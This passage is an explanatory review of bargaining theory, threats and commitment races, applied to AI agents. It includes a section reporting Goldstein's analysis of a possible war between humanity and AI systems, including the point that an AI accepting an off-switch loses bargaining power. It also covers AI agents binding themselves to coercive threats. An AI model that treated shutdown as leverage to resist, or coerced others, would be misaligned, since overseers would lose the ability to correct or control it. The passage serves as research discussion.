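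This example involves no costly threat, because if the vendors fail to agree, the first earns more by going to the beach anyway ($50 rather than $40). But suppose the first vendor could also shut down both stalls for the day, leaving both with nothing. Compared with meeting at the beach, the first vendor would lose $50 and the second $100. The second vendor could no longer guarantee that it earns more than the first, so the coco values would become $120 each. Having the power to shut down the stalls would therefore gain the first vendor $25 a day.

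Other solutions reward threats just as this formula does. When the players know all the payoffs and can pay each other, the best-known solutions with variable threats, including those of Nash and Selten, give the same answer. Kalai and Kalai also prove that the coco value is the only rule that meets six conditions, some of which are hard to dispute. For instance, the players should reach the largest possible total, and adding a fixed sum to one player's payoffs should raise that player's value by the same sum.

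Another of the six conditions, "monotonicity in actions", lets players benefit from threats. It requires that removing one of a player's options never make that player better off. A rule that meets this condition can never penalise a player for acquiring a weapon, and a rule that meets all six must sometimes reward a player for doing so. The condition sounds harmless because a player can always ignore an option it doesn't want, but a rule that ignores threats has to violate at least one of the six.

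Kalai and Kalai recommend the coco value for use by an arbitrator whom the parties can choose whether to use, and do not claim that it describes how people actually bargain. They restrict it to two players. The forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes an extension to larger groups, in which the players divide into two coalitions and each tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's.

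In games that unfold over time, an agent can have threat power without a weapon. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) applies a version of the coco value to games whose state changes with the players' moves. In a three-player example, no coalition smaller than the whole group has any threat over the game as a whole, but a player can still gain what the paper calls "local threat power" from its ability to steer the game towards valuable states.

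### Division rules that discourage arming

If parties arm to gain a better share through the power to harm, a different rule for dividing things might lead them to arm less. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, test this idea in a model of two parties with claims to the same land. Each first divides its labour between making guns and producing goods, and they cannot make an enforceable agreement about guns. They could then fight for all the land, but they prefer to divide it by a rule they both know in advance. More guns would give a party a better chance of winning a fight. "Guns" can also stand for spending on lawyers, and "fighting" for going to court.

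The three rules give the threat point different weights. Two of them use each party's "ideal" payoff, the most it could get from a deal that the other party would still prefer to fighting.

| Rule | How it divides the land | Guns made by identical parties |
|---|---|---|
| Split the surplus | Both gain equally over what they would get by fighting | Most |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Both get the same fraction of the way from their fighting payoff to their ideal | In between |
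| Equal sacrifice | Both fall short of their ideal by the same amount | Fewest |

Identical parties each get half the land under all three rules, so they are best off under the rule that leads them to make the fewest guns. Under split the surplus, a party that makes another gun gets the whole benefit of its stronger claim, while both parties share the loss from the smaller surplus. Under equal sacrifice, making a gun reduces a party's own ideal payoff and helps that party only by reducing the other's ideal payoff. The Nash solution was too hard to compare mathematically, but in simulations it behaved most like Kalai–Smorodinsky.

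Anbarci and colleagues conclude that norms against making threats can have real effects even if everyone still arms. On this view, a diplomat from a country with a large army who calls threats unacceptable may help maintain a convention that saves both sides money. Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining Versus Fighting*, also argues that division rules and bargaining norms have real economic effects, because arming and litigation change both what the parties can share and what they would get without a deal.

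The result doesn't carry over to the earlier example, in which the parties bargain over money. A's ideal is 14, since B would accept anything above −4, and B's ideal is 11. With the split of 6.5 and 3.5, each falls 7.5 short of its ideal, so equal sacrifice gives the same split as the Nash, split-the-surplus and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. If A improves its threat payoff by 1, B's ideal falls by 1, so a rule gives the same split whether it uses the threat point or the ideal point.

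With land, B's ideal falls by less. Each extra acre is worth less than the one before, so a little more land makes a party with almost none noticeably better off, while losing the same amount barely hurts a party with nearly all of it. This is why a party gains less from having guns under equal sacrifice than under split the surplus. The benefit of changing the rule depends on how the value of the disputed thing varies with the amount each side has, and AI agents that settle disputes in money would not benefit.

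The ranking also depends on the parties being fairly similar. Anbarci and colleagues varied the parties' resources and technology numerically and found that only substantial differences changed the ranking. When the differences were large enough, sometimes no rule was best for both parties.

*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* adds trade to the model. When the parties have a lot to gain from trade, either the equal sacrifice rule or the split the surplus rule can support peace without arming. Nash bargaining always leads to some arming, so both parties do worse under it when the gains from trade are that large. If the gains are small enough, the parties arm under every rule.

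### The ROSE value

The ROSE value (short for "random-order surplus extraction"), proposed in 2022, is meant to resist threats even when the parties bargain over money. For two players, a hypothetical coin toss decides who moves first. The first mover assumes that the other will respond in its own interest, and pays it just enough to choose the response that maximizes their combined payoff. If changing the first move as well would raise the combined payoff further, they change it, and the second mover keeps the extra gain. Each player's ROSE value is its average payoff over the two orders.

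We can illustrate this with new numbers for Alice's quarrel with Bob. Suppose Bob earns 10 by staying in the market and 2 by leaving, and his exit is worth 6 to Alice. Their combined payoff is 10 if he stays and 8 if he leaves. If Alice cannot harm Bob, he stays and keeps the 10, whoever moves first.

Now suppose Alice can spend 1 on advertisements that would hurt Bob by h wherever he went. If she moved first and ran them, their combined payoff would fall by h + 1, but the least she must leave Bob would fall by only h, so she would be 1 worse off. Under the ROSE value, the advertisements therefore gain her nothing, however harmful they are.

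But a threat is usually conditional, and Alice would want to run the advertisements only if Bob stayed. If h is more than 8 and Alice moves first, Bob would rather leave and keep 2, and Alice would get 6. Together they do better if he stays and pays her the 6, which leaves him with 4. If Bob moves first, he stays, and Alice gains nothing by spending money on advertisements. Averaged over the two orders, Alice gets 3 and Bob gets 7.

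| Harm to Bob if he stays | Alice and Bob under Nash's variable threats | Alice and Bob under the ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4, 6 | 3, 7 |
| 15 | 7, 3 | 3, 7 |

The ROSE value therefore still rewards conditional threats, the kind that matter most here, but it removes the reason to make them worse than necessary. Once the harm is large enough to make Bob leave, Alice gains nothing by increasing it, whereas under Nash's rule each further unit of harm gains her another half a unit.

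The rule is not monotonic in actions, since a player can sometimes do worse by having an extra option. It also leaves some honest sellers with very little. Suppose a baker has already baked a loaf and can only give it to a customer or throw it away. The baker loses nothing by handing it over, so the ROSE value gives the customer practically the whole benefit, even if the ingredients cost the baker a dollar. The coco value would split the benefit equally. The baker can avoid the problem by agreeing a price before baking, but the case shows that a rule that doesn't reward threats may also fail to reward sellers for providing goods.

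The mathematics is also unfinished. There is a proof that the ROSE value is the only rule with certain attractive properties when one player can act and the other can only pay, but no equally convincing proof when both can act. If the players cannot pay each other, a game may have several ROSE outcomes, and the players must then bargain over which to choose. No one has shown that rational agents would arrive at this rule by themselves.

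### Why a strong party might refuse

An agent that already has a strong threat has no obvious reason to accept a rule that ignores it. In the first example, A gets 6.5 if the threat counts and 5 if it doesn't. B can argue that the second result is fairer, but A would still lose 1.5 by accepting the rule.

The best time to propose a threat-resistant rule is before anyone knows who will be strong. If each side has an equal chance of being the only one armed, each can expect 4.5 on average under Nash's rule, after the cost of arming, compared with 5 if neither arms. If both expect to arm, each can expect 4 rather than 5. For this reason, a developer whose AI agents will serve both strong and weak customers might build in such a rule. But customers with strong threats could then do better by switching to an agent that will use those threats.

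B could also pay A not to arm. If only A can acquire the weapon and does so, A finishes with 5.5 and B with 3.5, and the 1 that A spends on it is wasted. They could save that 1 by bargaining over whether A arms, with that result as the threat point, and A would then finish with 6 and B with 4. A would still be coercing B, and would get 0.5 more by threatening to buy the weapon than by buying it.

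A threat-resistant rule therefore needs backing, such as an outside enforcer or a target that would rather let the talks fail than accept less than the rule gives it. Both sides also have to agree on which rule to follow. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, notes that classic bargaining solutions require agents to coordinate on what counts as a fair deal. If A holds out for the 6.5 it gets under Nash's rule and B holds out for the 5 it gets under a threat-resistant rule, their demands add up to 11.5 when there is only 10 to divide. If neither gives way and A carries out its threat, A ends with −1 and B with −4.

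## Why threats are carried out: hidden information and races to commit

When A holds out for 6.5, B holds out for 5 and A carries out its threat, both end up worse off than under either split. The same happens in the blackmail example when the target refuses and the threatener follows through. If both sides can foresee this, something must be keeping them from a deal.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked the same question about states. He argues that many explanations of war are inadequate because they show only that fighting can look attractive, even though it destroys things the two sides could have divided. Suppose two states dispute $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth $30 on average to each state, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

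This assumes that the states can divide what they are fighting over. Some things are hard to divide, such as the Spanish throne, and a dispute over who should take it led to the Franco-Prussian War. But states can usually add payments, link one issue to another or draw lots, which is apparently how Mafia families allocated construction contracts. Fearon therefore puts more weight on two other causes of war: information that one side hides, and promises that the other side cannot rely on.

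### Hidden strengths and costs

If each state is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies both. Fearon considers this explanation incomplete. Two rational states with the same information should arrive at the same odds, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't, and both could gain by sharing it. Likewise, a state unsure how much its rival minds fighting could ask.

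But it would have no reason to believe the answer. To extend Fearon's example, suppose state A makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing whether fighting would cost state B $20 or only $5. If the cost is $20, B values war at $30 and will let A take up to $70. If the cost is $5, B values war at $45 and will let A take only $55. A can demand $55 and be sure of getting it, or demand $70 and get either that or a war it values at $30. The larger demand gets A more on average if the chance that B's cost is $5 is below three in eight. B can't remove the risk by announcing that its cost is $5, because it would say the same if its cost were $20, to face the smaller demand.

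A threatener that always follows through can be in the same position. In the blackmail example, suppose one target in twelve would lose 12 by conceding, rather than 2. The threatener loses 10 when that target refuses, but gains 11 from the others. It knows that some of its threats will end in harm, but it can't tell which. With the $500 button, threats are profitable as long as fewer than two in three targets refuse, so a rational owner could end up pressing it after more than half of her threats. The less a threatener loses by inflicting harm, the more harm hidden information can cause.

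A side can make its claims more believable by taking steps such as mobilizing troops or signing an alliance, but Fearon points out that an action is informative only if a less determined state would hesitate to take it. Actions that carry a real risk of war meet that condition well, so an attempt to prevent a misunderstanding can start a war.

He finds the problem in the weeks before the First World War. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but it had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and a bluffing Russia would have given the same warning.

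Sometimes a state cannot prove its strength without losing it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at one in two if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and a plan for exploiting them. If Japan had tried to win concessions by explaining the plan, the plan might have stopped working. An AI agent that has found a flaw in a rival's security faces the same problem, since the rival can repair the flaw once it sees the proof.

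### Promises nobody can rely on

Two sides that know everything about each other may still fight if they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever is shot first is killed and cannot retaliate.

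An advantage to attacking first creates this problem between states. In the $100 example, suppose that whoever attacks first wins 80% of the time. A surprise attack is then worth $60 to either side, and no split of the $100 gives both that much. If the attacker wins only 60% of the time, any split between $40 and $60 is safe. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often large enough to rule out every bargain, but a narrower range of safe splits makes it more likely that a misjudgment caused by hidden information will lead to war.

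He considers preventive war more common. Suppose the two states must divide $100 in each of two rounds. A war in the first round costs each side $20 and gives the winner the money from both rounds. A's chance of winning is 20% now but will rise to 90% before the second round. B can expect $140 from fighting now. If B keeps the peace, A can give it at most $100 in the first round, and in the second A will be strong enough to take everything. B therefore attacks, although both states would prefer a deal that gave B $75 in each round. A would promise that now, but it would have no reason to keep the promise later.

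B attacks here because it fears the peace terms it would otherwise have to accept, even if A would never attack it. A could avoid the war by giving up some of its future strength, if it could do so reliably.

### Bargaining between AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to a possible conflict between people and AI systems whose goals oppose theirs. He considers systems roughly as powerful as humanity, since much weaker ones would pose little danger and much stronger ones would not need to bargain.

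Goldstein expects AI systems and people to disagree about who would win a war between them. Scores on AI benchmarks do not translate into odds of victory, no such war has been fought, and the systems may behave differently in a conflict from how they behaved in tests. Two sides facing the same uncertainty could still agree on the odds, but Goldstein replies that AI systems and people may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and that people may be overconfident because many assume AI systems will stay docile. These are plausible reasons to expect conflict, but by Fearon's strict standard they are failures of reasoning, and only information that one side lacks would explain a war between fully rational parties.

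The argument about shifting power fits Fearon's model better. More data and computing power make AI systems more capable, sometimes suddenly, and AI systems can also help improve their successors. Goldstein worries most about sudden jumps, because later work by Fearon suggests that rational parties can often reach a bargain when power shifts gradually. Goldstein adds that some of the most likely compromises would also shift power. An AI system that accepts an off-switch has less bargaining power in every later negotiation, as do people who let an AI system improve itself.

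Once a war has begun, it can also escalate because the two sides haven't agreed on a limit. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies have coordinated on conspicuous limits, such as a coastline or the rule against using nuclear weapons. An AI system may have no cities or civilians that an enemy could spare in return for its restraint.

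Goldstein proposes measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, building systems that reason more like people, and perhaps giving AI systems territory or political rights. Territory or rights would give the two sides more in common, but by his own argument would also shift power.

Some of these difficulties are smaller between two AI agents. Agents built on similar models may well interpret the same evidence in the same way. But shifts in power may be a bigger problem, because an agent's owner can upgrade it overnight. A rival that expects the upgrade has the same reason as state B to act first.

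### Binding oneself before looking

In Fearon's account, states fight because they can't commit to peace, but the ability to commit can also cause fights. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019), a post on an AI alignment forum, considers agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences, ignoring how the situation came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to any credible threat unless their reputation is at stake. Among such agents, whoever commits first can dictate terms to the rest, just as the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins a game of Chicken.

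An agent commits "first" if it binds itself before learning what its rival has done, even if the rival acted earlier. Its choice can't respond to a commitment it doesn't know about, so the rival can't use that commitment to make it yield. Each agent therefore has a reason to bind itself before finding out what the other has done. If both commit to not yielding, neither can back down, and both suffer the resulting conflict.

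The Chicken payoffs show how fear of losing the race to commit can push an agent to commit blindly. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has already bound itself to stand firm. If the rival hasn't, it will yield. An agent that binds itself without checking gets −10 if the rival is already bound and 1 if not, an average of −1.2. If the agent can safely check first, it yields to a bound rival for −2, and otherwise both yield for 0. That averages −0.4, so checking is better. But if an unbound rival would use the delay to bind itself, checking always leads to −2, and the agent does better to bind itself blindly. An agent that can wait safely should bind itself without checking only if the chance that its rival is already bound is below 1/9. An agent that expects to lose the race by waiting should do so whenever that chance is below 3/11.

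In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems that mean no harm each think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet, and each sees the other as a bully.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions agree when the parties can pay each other in money, so this example excludes payments. Suppose A and B must share 12 hours of computing time and get nothing if they fail to agree. Each hour is worth 1 to whoever uses it, but B can't use more than six. The Nash solution gives them six hours each. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives each the same fraction of the most it could use, here two thirds, so A gets eight hours and B gets four. If A follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, they claim 14 hours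 in total, and each has bound itself to punish the other. If they swap rules, A claims six hours and B claims four, and there is no conflict. Agents that follow different rules therefore need not end up in conflict, but neither can tell in advance whether they will.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that intelligent agents would see this coming. He replies that they would all benefit from learning more before they commit, but each has a reason to commit earlier, when it knows less. Another objection is that brutal threats are rare among people. He answers that an AI system could bind itself just by changing its code, and that some systems may be hard to retaliate against. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily had no way to make the threat binding.

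He described his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, and he gave no estimate in the post of how likely such a race is. His argument is also about agents that are cowards in his sense, which excludes any agent that resents being bullied and will accept a loss to resist.

### Programs that read each other

Commitments that depend on the other side's commitments offer a way out. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz formalized them in 2004 as the program game, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before acting. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes his solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Neither player gains by submitting anything else, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium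 even in a single round.

In Chicken, the matching program yields to an exact copy of itself and stands firm against everything else. The table compares it with a program that always stands firm and with one that reads its opponent and plays the best reply. Each cell lists the row program's payoff first.

| | Against "always firm" | Against "best reply" | Against "matching" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always firm | −10, −10 | 1, −2 | −10, −10 |
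| Best reply | −2, 1 | no answer | −2, 1 |
| Matching | −10, −10 | 1, −2 | 0, 0 |

When both players use the same program, each gets 0. A player that switches to any other program faces an opponent that stands firm, so it gets at most −2.

The best-reply program yields whenever it can work out that the other program will not. This looks sensible, because the program never crashes into one whose behaviour it can work out, but it also means that the program loses to any opponent that always stands firm.

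Two best-reply programs cannot finish their calculations, because each has to predict a choice that depends on a prediction of its own. Their designers therefore have to add a fallback. If both programs fall back on yielding, they get 0 each, and if both fall back on standing firm, they crash. Even if both fall back on yielding, the choice between the programs "best reply" and "always firm" is still a game of Chicken, with the same payoffs as the original and "best reply" in place of yielding.

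The matching program avoids this, but only if both players submit exactly the same text. Suppose two owners independently write matching programs and one adds a blank line. Neither program recognises the other, so both stand firm and each owner loses 10. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each owner would lose only 1 from the same mismatch. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* describes work that removes the need for identical text by using programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other will too.

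Another design, by Oesterheld, relies on simulation. Adapted to Chicken, the program yields outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates how the opponent's program would play against it and copies that move. The chance of yielding outright ensures that the chain of simulations eventually stops. Two such programs always yield to each other, even if their code differs. An opponent that always stands firm gets −9.45 on average against this program and would do better to yield. But if that opponent has already bound itself to stand firm, the two still crash 95% of the time.

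Tennenholtz also proved that program games have a great many equilibria, much as the folk theorems imply for repeated games. When programs playing Chicken can read each other, both yielding can be an equilibrium, but so can one player winning outright. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that agents would have to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and that they may implement commitments in incompatible ways.

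### Revealing a secret on conditions

Tennenholtz's players have no private information apart from their programs. DiGiovanni and Clifton extend the idea to players who do, which covers the first of Fearon's two causes. In their example, one country offers to split some territory with another, and they go to war if the other refuses. The country making the offer doesn't know whether the other has a strong army. If it thinks this is unlikely enough, it makes a low offer, which a strong opponent refuses.

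The second country could let inspectors in to see how strong its army is. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences, which the first country could then attack. Without an inspection, the first country would have to guess which of two locations to attack, and it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. The second country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war happens even though that country could have proved its strength.

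Conditional disclosure removes this obstacle. Each side submits a device, such as a program, that reveals its information only if the other side's device commits that side to an agreed response. Here, the second country would admit inspectors only if the first had committed to offer an acceptable split and not to exploit the weak point. If the first country submits any other device, it learns nothing and faces punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with such devices can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each agent at least as much in expectation as it would get under the harshest punishment the others could impose without revealing their private information.

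The conditions are demanding. An agent must be able to prove what it discloses, so that it can't pass off a weak army as a strong one, and its commitments must be binding and readable. The agents must start from the same beliefs about what each might be hiding. Many devices could form an equilibrium, so the agents must also settle on compatible ones. DiGiovanni and Clifton present the result as an upper limit on cooperation and acknowledge that existing systems lacked these abilities. They also construct programs that approximately implement the result without requiring identical text.

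Openness would prevent some harm without preventing coercion. In the case of the threatener with twelve targets, one target would lose 12 by conceding. If that target could prove this, the threatener would leave it alone, and nobody would be harmed. The other eleven would still concede, so the threatener's profit would rise from 1 to 11. With only ten targets, one of which would refuse, a threatener that can't tell them apart makes no threats, because threatening all ten would gain it 9 and lose it 10. If it learned which target to avoid, it would threaten the other nine.

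### Would capable agents avoid the race?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. A sensible agent would refuse an excessive demand just often enough that the other agent could expect to gain no more from it than from a fair one. Agents would then gain nothing by committing early, so they would have no reason to race.

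Kokotajlo agreed that truly rational agents would probably handle these cases well, but he was less sure that the AI systems people actually build would. Standard accounts of rationality tell an agent to play the best reply to what others do, which makes it what he calls a coward. Developers might build such an agent deliberately, or a system might pick up the idea early and commit itself before it knew better.

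Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, doubted that a good solution exists even in theory. He had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one particular game, but Dai did not know how to turn that into a general way of making decisions.

Another difficulty, raised by DiGiovanni, is that a policy of resisting unfair demands deters only opponents that adapt to it, and a would-be exploiter has the same reason as its target to bind itself instead of adapting. Kokotajlo partly agreed. In his view, an agent that never gives in cannot be coerced, but it may still suffer a great deal of harm from agents that bound themselves before they knew about it. He expected few agents to bind themselves this way, because an agent that expects many others to resist has less reason to become a bully.

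A later paper, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), argues that agents need not hurry, because each can take as long as it likes to choose its commitment, provided it does not examine its rival's first. On this view, since neither side can yet see the other's demands, neither gains by making an outrageous one, and both should aim for a fair split.

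The post also proposes a way to limit losses when demands overlap slightly. Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each then destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each punishment triggers further punishment, but the shares level off at 47% each, so only 6% of the pie is lost. Losses rise quickly as demands grow. Under the same rule, two sides that each demand 60% end with 20% each, and two that each demand two thirds end with nothing.

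Within days, the author found a potentially fatal flaw in the main argument. An agent might add an exception to its policy so that it yields to any opponent that committed itself without knowing about the exception. This seems to have no downside for the agent, since the exception can't encourage opponents that don't know about it. But if many agents reason this way, blind stubbornness becomes advantageous after all. The author still thought that graduated punishment could keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

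The disagreement is about whether an agent can keep learning without becoming easier to exploit. Martín Soto describes a trade-off between fixing a policy in advance and adjusting it to new information. An agent that fixes its policy early is safe from anything it might learn about a rival's commitments, but it also can't correct a policy that turns out to be a mistake. He grants that many kinds of learning may look safe enough in practice. Kokotajlo suggests an agent could use this by continuing to study bargaining in general while putting off detailed thought about what particular opponents might do. That would help an agent in the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky example, provided its rival was equally patient.

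Kokotajlo also suggests that developers needn't write a bargaining strategy into their systems, because the systems could work one out later. Stefan Torges, in an article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that developers cannot safely delegate the whole problem, and that they are better placed to coordinate than the more far-sighted systems that will succeed them. A developer today knows little about how its systems will compare with a rival's, so it has less to lose by agreeing on a common approach. By the time the systems are wise enough to choose well, some may already have made binding commitments. Systems that learn from people or defer to them may also inherit human weaknesses, such as often giving in to threats.

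DiGiovanni would leave the choice of bargaining strategy mostly to more capable AI systems, but wants developers to first install safeguards that limit the damage if those strategies clash. These safeguards would be safe Pareto improvements, changes in how agents play that leave no party worse off.

### A model of the time before bargaining

In a standard program game, both players choose their programs simultaneously and then make no further decisions. Commitment races concern what happens before that choice. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) therefore divides an encounter between two AI agents into two phases, separated by T, the first moment when each agent knows which single program the other has committed to.

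Before T, an agent can take three kinds of action. It can commit to one program or to a limit on the programs it will consider, such as never accepting less than half. It can open or close channels through which it would learn about the other agent's commitments. Or it can prepare, for example by thinking longer or by developing better ways to prove what it has committed to.

After T, the programs take over. Each reports its demand and what it will do if they fail to agree, which may be to walk away or to start a fight. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. If one agent has locked in a demand for 50% and the other for 70%, both do what their programs specify for failing to agree.

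A program can be more flexible than a fixed demand. In DiGiovanni's example, one agent's program demands everything if it can prove that the other's program would eventually accept. Otherwise it insists on at least half and fights if they disagree. It would exploit a program that always makes its best reply, could share equally with one that also insists on half, and would fight one that insists on 70%.

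The model also covers partial commitments. An agent might hand its later decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory. A developer might publish rules that outsiders can audit, requiring its AI to bargain impartially. Such commitments let an agent rule out some bad outcomes early and leave the rest of its strategy open until it knows more.

Closing a channel can be useful for the same reason. Suppose an agent wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that it has committed to it. Its rival might exploit the delay by committing to a high demand, but only if the rival expects the agent to learn of the demand and give way. The agent can remove this reason to hurry by visibly closing the channel. But the rival can do the same, and both may then commit to high demands without seeing each other's.

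In DiGiovanni's model, every commitment is fully credible, only two agents meet at a time, and neither has private information in Fearon's sense. The model also omits reputation and human developers' choices. He doesn't expect hidden information or doubtful commitments to change which remedies are most promising, but he has not shown this. One reason for caution is that a threatener can gain by learning which targets to avoid.

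He also does not assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium or have accurate beliefs about each other before T. Two agents can each choose a program that is sensible against the opponent they expect, face a different opponent, and end up fighting, even though every commitment was credible and neither agent concealed a weakness. The model is qualitative, so it cannot be used to estimate how often this would happen.

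## Telling threats from offers, and refusing to give in

Kokotajlo's two AI systems each resolved to punish bullies, and they fought because they defined bullying differently. An agent with a refusal policy, a standing rule of not conceding to threats or of conceding only with a chosen probability, similarly has to define what counts as a threat. If its definition is too narrow, others can shape their demands to get around the rule, and if it is too broad, the agent will turn down ordinary trades.

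### Nozick's test

Threats and offers have the same form. "Your money or your life" is a threat if it comes from a robber, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* notes that a drug company could propose the same exchange to a dying patient.

The philosopher Robert Nozick opened the modern debate with a 1969 essay, also called "Coercion". In simplified form, his account says that Alice coerces Bob into not doing something if six conditions hold:

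1. She aims to keep him from doing it.
2. She communicates a claim to him.
3. According to the claim, if he does it, she will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less attractive to him than not doing it.
4. He finds the claim credible.
5. He does not do it.
6. Part of his reason is to make that consequence less likely.

If Bob believes Alice's threat about the advertisements but stays in the market anyway, the last two conditions fail, and on this account she has only attempted coercion. A refusal policy has to classify a proposal before anyone knows whether it will succeed, so it needs a definition of a threat rather than of coercion.

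Nozick separates threats from offers by comparing them with a baseline, roughly what would have happened otherwise. Every conditional proposal describes one outcome for accepting and another for refusing. If the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than the baseline, the proposal is a threat, and otherwise it is an offer. A robber's victim would rather hand over her valuables than be hurt, and being hurt is worse than the baseline, in which she keeps them unharmed, so the robber is making a threat. A travel agent's customer would rather pay for a holiday than go without one, but people don't normally get free holidays, so going without is no worse than the baseline and the travel agent is making an offer.

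Some proposals combine a reward for complying with a penalty for refusing. Philosophers call these "throffers", and Kennedy's final proposal in the Cuban missile crisis was one. Under the test, throffers are threats because the penalty leaves the recipient below the baseline, so an agent can't turn a threat into an offer by adding a small payment.

### What would happen, or what ought to happen

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which could mean what we would predict or what morality requires. In his example of a case where these differ, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to spare him a beating if he does a certain task. This is an offer when compared with what the slave can expect, because refusing leaves him no worse off than usual, but it is a threat when compared with how people ought to treat him. When the two baselines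 disagree, Nozick used the one the recipient would prefer, which makes the proposal a threat.

A purely predictive baseline would be easy for an AI threatener to exploit. Alice could start running her advertisements without making any demand, wait until Bob expected them, and then propose to stop if he left the market. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, agents often began with punishment rather than words, so this loophole is a practical concern. Bob could close it by setting the baseline at how things stood before Alice first hurt him, but then they would have to agree on who started the quarrel.

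The alternative is to judge a proposal by what the recipient is owed. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer holds that a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than it ought to be, often because the proposer would violate its rights. For the threat to be coercive, the recipient must also have no reasonable choice but to give in. This account handles the slave case, but it makes justified coercion, such as law enforcement, hard to describe. It also requires the parties to agree about rights, and agents that serve rival principals may not.

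Two other baselines are meant to avoid the choice. Michael Gorr always sets the baseline by the recipient's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that customers would prefer free electricity, so an ordinary warning about an unpaid bill would count as coercion. Harry Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which is how well off the recipient would be if the proposer were not involved. An ethics handout, *Coercion* (2026), gives Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than they expected, but he is just making them a poorer offer.

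The table applies three of these baselines to the cases so far and to a hard case that a reader raised with Linsefors. In that case, one agent would gain 1 from an act that makes another agent lose 100, and it asks for 90 in return for not acting.

| Proposal | Compared with what was expected | Compared with what is owed | Compared with the proposer's absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robber demands valuables | Threat | Threat | Threat |
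| Travel agent sells a holiday | Offer | Offer | Offer |
| Slave owner proposes to skip a beating | Offer | Threat | Threat |
| Merchant raises his prices | Threat, until customers get used to them | Offer | Offer |
| Agent asks for 90 not to do the act | Offer | Depends on its right to act | Threat |

In the hard case, the baselines give different answers because the agent would act anyway. The agent may be entitled to build a wall on its own land that would block a neighbour's view, and to ask for money not to, but it isn't entitled to dump waste in the neighbour's well or to ask for money not to. Subtracting the agent gives the same answer in both situations, and would count even a request for 2 as a threat. Gorr's approach is similarly broad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he accepts that if Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's television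 habits, Smith would be coercing Jones by proposing to change them for a fee.

Some philosophers reject baselines as the starting point. *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson 2010) calls Nozick's line of thought the "pressure" approach, because it identifies coercion with the pressure threats put on the target's will. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* contrasts accounts centred on the target's situation with accounts centred on the coercer. An older tradition, from Aquinas to Kant, associated coercion with the power to enforce decisions, by direct force as well as by threats. This older view would cover an agent that punishes first and never states a demand, but it gives a target less help in deciding whether to accept a price.

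*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of AI negotiations, labels a message as threatening if it states or implies bad consequences for not complying, applies pressure, and aims to change the partner's behaviour. For example, an agent makes a threat if it says it will take everything from a shared supply, which would cancel both agents' results, unless its partner leaves it the stone it wants. A neutral reminder that both results will be cancelled if the agents take too much does not count. This definition works for sorting transcripts, but a refusal policy that relied on it would give threateners a reason to present their intentions as neutral facts.

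### Definitions from game theory

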